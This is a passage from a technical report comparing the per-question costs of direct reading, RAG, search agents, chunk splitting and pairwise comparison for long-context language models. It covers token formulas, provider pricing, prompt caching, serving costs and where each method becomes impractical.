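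## What does each method cost as the input grows, and where does cost stop it?

The cost of direct reading and fixed splitting grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. RAG costs almost the same at any length, and a search agent's cost depends on how many steps it takes. The cost of comparing every part of a text with every other part grows with the square of the length. One question about a 250,000-token text costs about $1.02 when Claude Opus 5.5 reads it directly, $0.05 with RAG, and $56 when the model compares all pairs of 5,000-token chunks. For a single question about a text of up to a million tokens, only the all-pairs comparison is too expensive. Direct reading reaches the context window limit before it becomes too expensive, and RAG is limited by the evidence it fails to retrieve.

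### Tokens per question

Providers charge by the token, and an output token usually costs five times as much as an input token, but input still makes up most of the bill for long texts. If the text has *N* tokens, direct reading takes *N* input tokens per question. RAG processes *N* tokens once to build its index, then only the retrieved chunks for each question.

Fixed splitting reads all *N* tokens in pieces of *c*. Each call also needs *h* tokens of instructions and writes a report of *r* tokens, which the merging call then reads:

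$$N\left(1+\frac{h+r}{c}\right)$$

With 5,000-token pieces, 500 tokens of instructions and 200-token reports, the overhead is 14%.

An agent that keeps its history receives everything again at each step. If every step adds *d* tokens, the total over *T* steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\,t=\frac{d\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

At 2,000 tokens a step, 20 steps take 420,000 input tokens and 40 steps take 1.64 million, almost four times as many. The formula doesn't include the text's length, so a search that finds the answer in 20 steps uses as many input tokens in a short text as in a long one. But an agent that has to read everything needs more steps as the text grows. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step are new text, reading Harrow's 200,000 tokens takes 133 steps and 17.8 million input tokens, 89 times the length of the reports.

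Comparing all pairs of chunks takes about half the square of the number of chunks in calls, and each call reads two chunks:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^2\times 2c=\frac{N^2}{c}$$

Reading every pair of chunks together takes fewer tokens when the chunks are larger. For a text of a million tokens, the total is about 200 million tokens with chunks of 5,000 and about 20 million with chunks of 50,000. But a pair of the larger chunks puts 100,000 tokens in each call, and many models lose accuracy at that length.

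An RLM can follow any of these patterns. Looping over the whole text costs about as much as fixed splitting, and running a few searches costs about as much as an agent's searches. The root model's history adds to the cost in either case.

### One question at four lengths

Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input that the model has recently processed costs $0.20 per million to reuse, and storing it for five minutes costs $5 per million. The table applies these prices with the following assumptions:

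- The final answer takes 1,000 output tokens.
- RAG supplies 20 chunks of 400 tokens.
- The search agent takes 20 steps of 2,000 tokens, including 500 that it writes, and reuses its stored history.
- Splitting and pairwise comparison use 5,000-token pieces, 500 tokens of instructions and 200-token reports. Ordinary code combines the pairwise reports.

| Method | 50,000 tokens | 250,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
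|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | $0.22 | $1.02 | $1.22 | Too long |
| RAG | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Search agent | $0.48 | $0.48 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Fixed splitting | $0.29 | $1.36 | $1.63 | $5.38 |
| All pairs of chunks | $2.07 | $56.35 | $81.42 | $915.40 |

A million-token text fills Opus 5.5's context window, leaving no room for a question or an answer. A 900,000-token text would cost $3.62. RAG also needs an index, but that is cheap, since OpenAI's small embedding model costs $0.02 per million tokens, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

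OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for November 2026 shows GPT-6.2 Astra at exactly twice these rates for input, output and reused input, and GPT-6.2 Sol at exactly half, so the methods rank in the same order by cost on all three models.

The costs of real agents vary much more than the table suggests. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, an RLM's cost per problem varied about twelvefold between tasks, although the longest input was at most about twice as long as the shortest.

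### Price steps for long prompts

Some providers charge more per token once a prompt passes a certain length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page, a prompt of more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal input price and 1.5 times the normal output price, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. At the normal input price of $4 per million tokens, reading 250,000 tokens costs $1.00, while reading 300,000 costs $2.40 because of the higher rate. Four Harrow reports, at about 260,000 tokens in total, would stay just below the threshold and cost $1.04 to read, while five would cost $2.60.

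The $4 rate was a promotion that ran until 30 November 2026. The previous price was $5, according to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. At that price the two prompts would cost $1.25 and $3.00.

A price step like this makes splitting the input cheaper than reading it directly. At the promotional rates, 300,000 tokens cost about $1.63 when split into 5,000-token pieces, which stay below the threshold, and $2.43 in one prompt, including the answer.

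These surcharges have become less common. In 2025, Anthropic charged $6 per million tokens instead of $3 when a request to Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 had more than 200,000 input tokens. It dropped the premium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that OpenAI and Google still charged extra at the time. In May, Google still doubled the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. In October, OpenAI's *Flagship models* list gave GPT-6 Astra a long-context rate of $20 per million input tokens instead of $10. The November list gives a single rate for each model but doesn't state that the surcharge has ended, so only a real bill would confirm the price of prompts above 272,000 tokens.

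Base prices can also change abruptly. Google lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens through December 2026 and $1.50 from January 2027, which raises the input cost of a 250,000-token prompt from $0.19 to $0.38.

### Many questions about one text

With prompt caching, the provider stores a text's KV cache, and a later prompt that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it at a discount. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reading it costs 10% of the input price on most Claude models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1. Five-minute storage saves money from the second question about the same text, and one-hour storage from the third.

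Suppose Harrow's staff ask 100 questions within an hour about a 250,000-token text, using Opus 5.5.

| Method | First question | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading, no cache | $1.02 | $102.00 |
| Direct reading, one-hour cache | $2.02 | $8.95 |
| RAG | $0.05 | $5.20 |
| Fixed splitting, no cache | $1.36 | $136.20 |
| Fixed splitting, one-hour cache | $2.36 | $43.15 |

Caching cuts the cost of direct reading from about 20 times that of RAG to less than twice. Splitting gains less from caching because the model still has to write 50 new reports for every question.

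On Opus 5.5, reading 160,000 cached tokens costs the same as reading the 8,000 new tokens that RAG supplies. If the text is shorter than 160,000 tokens and questions arrive often enough to keep it cached, RAG saves no input cost after the first question. The break-even length is 80,000 tokens if cached tokens cost 10% as much as new ones, and 320,000 if they cost 2.5% as much.

The cache helps only if the text comes first in the prompt and the question comes after it. That rules out putting the question before the text as well, which helped in Liu and colleagues' lookup test. Any change near the start of the text also forces the model to process everything after the change again. If the provider finds only a fraction *h* of the text in its cache, the average price per token is

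$$h\,P_{\text{cache}}+(1-h)\,P_{\text{in}}$$

If the cache hit rate *h* is 90% and cached input costs 5% of the full price, the average input price is 14.5% of the full price, almost three times the price of a complete match.

When questions arrive far apart, the cached text may expire before the next one. OpenAI lets customers store a prompt for 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. For a 250,000-token text on GPT-6.2 Astra, that costs $5.00 up front and $0.10 per later question, compared with $2.00 per question without a cache. Google instead charges for storage by the hour. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, storage costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour and each reuse saves $0.675 per million, so one reuse an hour covers the fee. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, storage cost $4.50 per million tokens per hour in May 2026, and a text under 200,000 tokens needed three reuses an hour to cover it.

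The computing cost of a cached prompt is far smaller than these discounts suggest. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop graphics card. At 65,536 tokens, a request took 48.1 seconds when the model had to read the text and 0.21 seconds when the text was already in the cache. The cached request cost 237 times less. As the text grew, the time for an uncached request rose almost in proportion, while the time for a cached one barely changed. The test leaves out the memory a commercial provider needs to hold thousands of customers' caches.

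### What the extra tokens buy

Hamilton and colleagues call the extra cost of direct reading a "token tax". In their June 2026 comparison on factory manuals, direct reading used an average of 247,754 input tokens per question and RAG with embedding search used 8,399. Averaged over the two models tested, a question cost $0.118 with direct reading and $0.005 with RAG.

| Model and method | Correct answers (%) | Cost per question |
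|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, direct reading | 75.9 | $0.186 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, RAG | 67.3 | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, direct reading | 70.4 | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, RAG | 63.6 | $0.002 |

Each additional correct answer from direct reading cost about $2.07 with the mini model and $0.71 with the nano model. That is cheap for a question about how to stop a robot safely but expensive for a free chatbot. The nano model with direct reading was slightly more accurate than the mini model with RAG, but it cost seven times as much.

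The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Of 324 matched pairs of answers, only direct reading was right in 52 and only RAG was right in 27. Some answers may have been wrongly marked incorrect, however, because the grading model sometimes rejected a response for stating that the manuals lacked the information when the reference answer relied on facts from outside them.

The costs match the full list price with no cache discount, although every prompt contained the same manuals in the same order. If the provider had charged 10% of the list price for reused input, direct reading with the mini model would have cost about 2 cents per question after the first, under three times the cost of RAG instead of 27 times. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building and storing the search index, which Hamilton and colleagues describe as comparatively small.

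Direct reading had a median response time of 2.8 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for RAG, though the difference in average times could be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that retrieval itself takes time and that caching may have sped up the long prompts.

### Agents that reread their own history

For agents, the cost of a token depends on when it enters the conversation. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, estimate the cost of a token that the model rereads *n* times as

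$$(1.25+0.1\,n)\,P_{\text{in}}$$

Writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and each later step adds a tenth of the input price. A token therefore costs 1.25 times the input price if it enters at the last step and 11.15 times if it enters at the first of 100 steps, so a long search result is most expensive when it comes early.

With the assumptions used for Opus 5.5 above, each step adds about $0.02 for new input and output. After about step 50, rereading the history costs more than that per step. A 20-step run costs $0.48 and a 100-step run costs $3.98, or $41.40 without a cache.

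Weinberger and Hozez tested whether shortening tool outputs reduces this cost. Their main experiment covered 2,908 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on 103 tasks. Cache writes and reads accounted for about 80% of the bill. The most aggressive compression removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs but raised the bill by 6.8%. In some runs, the agent needed extra steps to recover the removed information, and it reread the whole history at each one. Tool outputs accounted for only about 3.3% of costs, because the agent's fixed instructions and tool definitions made up about three quarters. The coding tasks averaged about 4.5 steps, so tool outputs would probably make up a larger share of the cost in a long search through documents.

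Belcak and colleagues also published the cost per question of their search agents. The table gives these costs at list prices, with the agent's active context capped at 16,000 tokens. The last column is their estimate of the cost of the same run if providers charged less for short contexts.

| Test and model | Baseline | Search, list price | Search, estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loong, Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.85 | $0.31 | $0.06 |
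| Loong, GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.68 | $0.26 | $0.05 |
| AA-LCR, Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.52 | $0.27 | $0.05 |
| AA-LCR, GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.38 | $0.12 | $0.02 |
| LongBench v2, GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.04 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.07 |

At list prices, search cut costs by about half to two thirds on Loong and AA-LCR, where the baseline read the full documents, but raised them slightly on LongBench v2. On FRAMES, both versions searched Wikipedia and only one compacted its history. Compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cost by 31% because the model had to write summaries and reread some articles, and it lost part of its cache each time the history changed.

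The tightest limit sometimes cost more than a looser one. On Loong, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26 per question with a 16,000-token limit and $0.16 with 48,000, because it wrote more than twice as many output tokens under the smaller limit.

### Why long contexts cost more to serve

List prices don't reflect the full cost of a long context. The KV cache has to stay in fast memory while the model writes an answer. If the cache takes 250 kilobytes per token, a 16,000-token conversation needs 4 gigabytes and a 256,000-token conversation needs 64. A server with 300 gigabytes free could handle 75 of the short conversations at once but only four of the long ones.

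Belcak and colleagues measured how input length affects the cost of output tokens on servers with 8 or 16 Nvidia H100 processors. They sent requests of random length up to a given limit, had the model write exactly 1,024 tokens for each, and increased the number of simultaneous requests until they found the highest output rate. They converted that rate into a cost per output token at $3.85 per processor-hour. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied this cost by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

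Every request was an opening section of the same text, which the model had already processed, so the measurements exclude the work of reading the input. They may also understate the memory problem, since different customers' texts would each need a separate cache. The effect was smaller on a desktop computer handling one request at a time, where several models took about twice as long per token at their longest contexts as at short ones.

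The estimated prices in the last column of the table above come from these measurements. Belcak and colleagues took the average ratio, about one fifth, as the cost of an output token at 16,000 tokens relative to a full window. For a context limit *W* of at least 16,000 tokens, their estimated price is

$$P(W)=P_{\max}\left[0.2+0.8\,\frac{W-16{,}000}{W_{\max}-16{,}000}\right]$$

*P*<sub>max</sub> is the list price, and *W*<sub>max</sub> is 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 272,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 48,000-token limit on Opus 4.5 gives a price equal to 34% of the list price.

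On this basis, Belcak and colleagues report savings of 4.4 to 233 times on long-input tests. No provider offers such a discount, and the estimate applies measurements from three open-weight models to two commercial models whose designs are secret. It also cuts the price of input tokens by the same factor as output tokens, although the experiment measured only output, and input made up almost all of the baseline's cost on Loong. On LongBench v2, the 4.4-fold saving for GPT-5.6 Sol comes entirely from the estimated discount, since search cost more than the baseline at list prices. At list prices, the 233-fold saving on the needle test would be 70-fold.

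### Cheaper attention

The cost gap between short and long contexts may be shrinking. Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. In Step 3.7 Flash, three of every four layers attend only to the last 512 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, those layers need almost no cache, so the whole cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. Qwen 3 Coder Next replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, the fixed-size recurrent design from the StateBench experiments.

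Providers can also compress the cache by storing its numbers less precisely. Belcak and colleagues stored Kimi K2.6's cache with 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16.

Costs rose with length under both techniques. Kimi's output cost 5.6 times as much at 256,000 tokens as at 16,000, and Qwen 3 Coder Next had the steepest increase of the three models. Qwen's remaining attention layers process the whole text, so their cost grows with length while the other layers' cost stays fixed. A steep ratio can mean that short contexts are unusually cheap, so Qwen isn't necessarily the most expensive model to run.

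Prices also suggest that long contexts are getting cheaper. Cached tokens cost 10% of the input price on GPT-6 Astra and 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic now charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. The provider's own cost per token may still rise with length, because a provider can set one price that covers the average request and lose money on the longest.

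### Where each method stops

A budget of $10 per question, at the Opus 5.5 prices, makes the limits easier to compare.

| Method | What stops it | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Window size | Just under 1 million tokens |
| RAG | Lost evidence | No cost limit, but counting fails at 200,000 tokens |
| Search agent with full history | Money and time | 179 steps for $10 |
| Fixed splitting | Lost evidence, then money | 1.9 million tokens for $10 |
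| Running notes | Lost evidence and time | About 1 million tokens for $10 |
| RLM | Money and time | Depends on the number of sub-calls |
| All pairs of chunks | Money | About 105,000 tokens for $10 |

Direct reading would stay within the budget up to about 2.5 million tokens, but a million-token window can't hold that much. For people who ask many questions spread out over time, it can become too expensive at shorter lengths, because they pay for the model to read the text each time.

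A search agent can avoid the growing cost of its history by deleting old results, but it risks losing evidence. Lu, Lin and colleagues built simulated agent transcripts in which every observation was essential, which is harsher than most searches. Deleting any one of the early observations lowered the success rate from 100% to 1% or less.

Keeping running notes costs more than processing pieces in parallel because the model rewrites its notes after every piece. With 1,024-token notes, a million-token text costs about $9.30, compared with $5.38 for parallel processing. The steps also have to run in order. At five seconds each, the 700 steps for a 3.5-million-token text would take almost an hour. Independent pieces can run at the same time, and they suit Anthropic's half-price batch service for work that can wait. An agent can't easily use that service because each of its steps depends on the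 result of the last.

Comparing every item with every other is the only task here that becomes too expensive at the length of ordinary company reports. Checking every pair of Harrow's shop entries for contradictions would take about 117 million input tokens and cost about $470 on Opus 5.5, and a fourth report would raise that to about $830. The same input would cost about $12 on GPT-6 Luna, at its October 2026 price of $0.10 per million tokens, but a smaller model may miss more contradictions. Because the cost grows with the square of the length, a model that costs one fortieth as much can handle a text only about six times as long for the same money.
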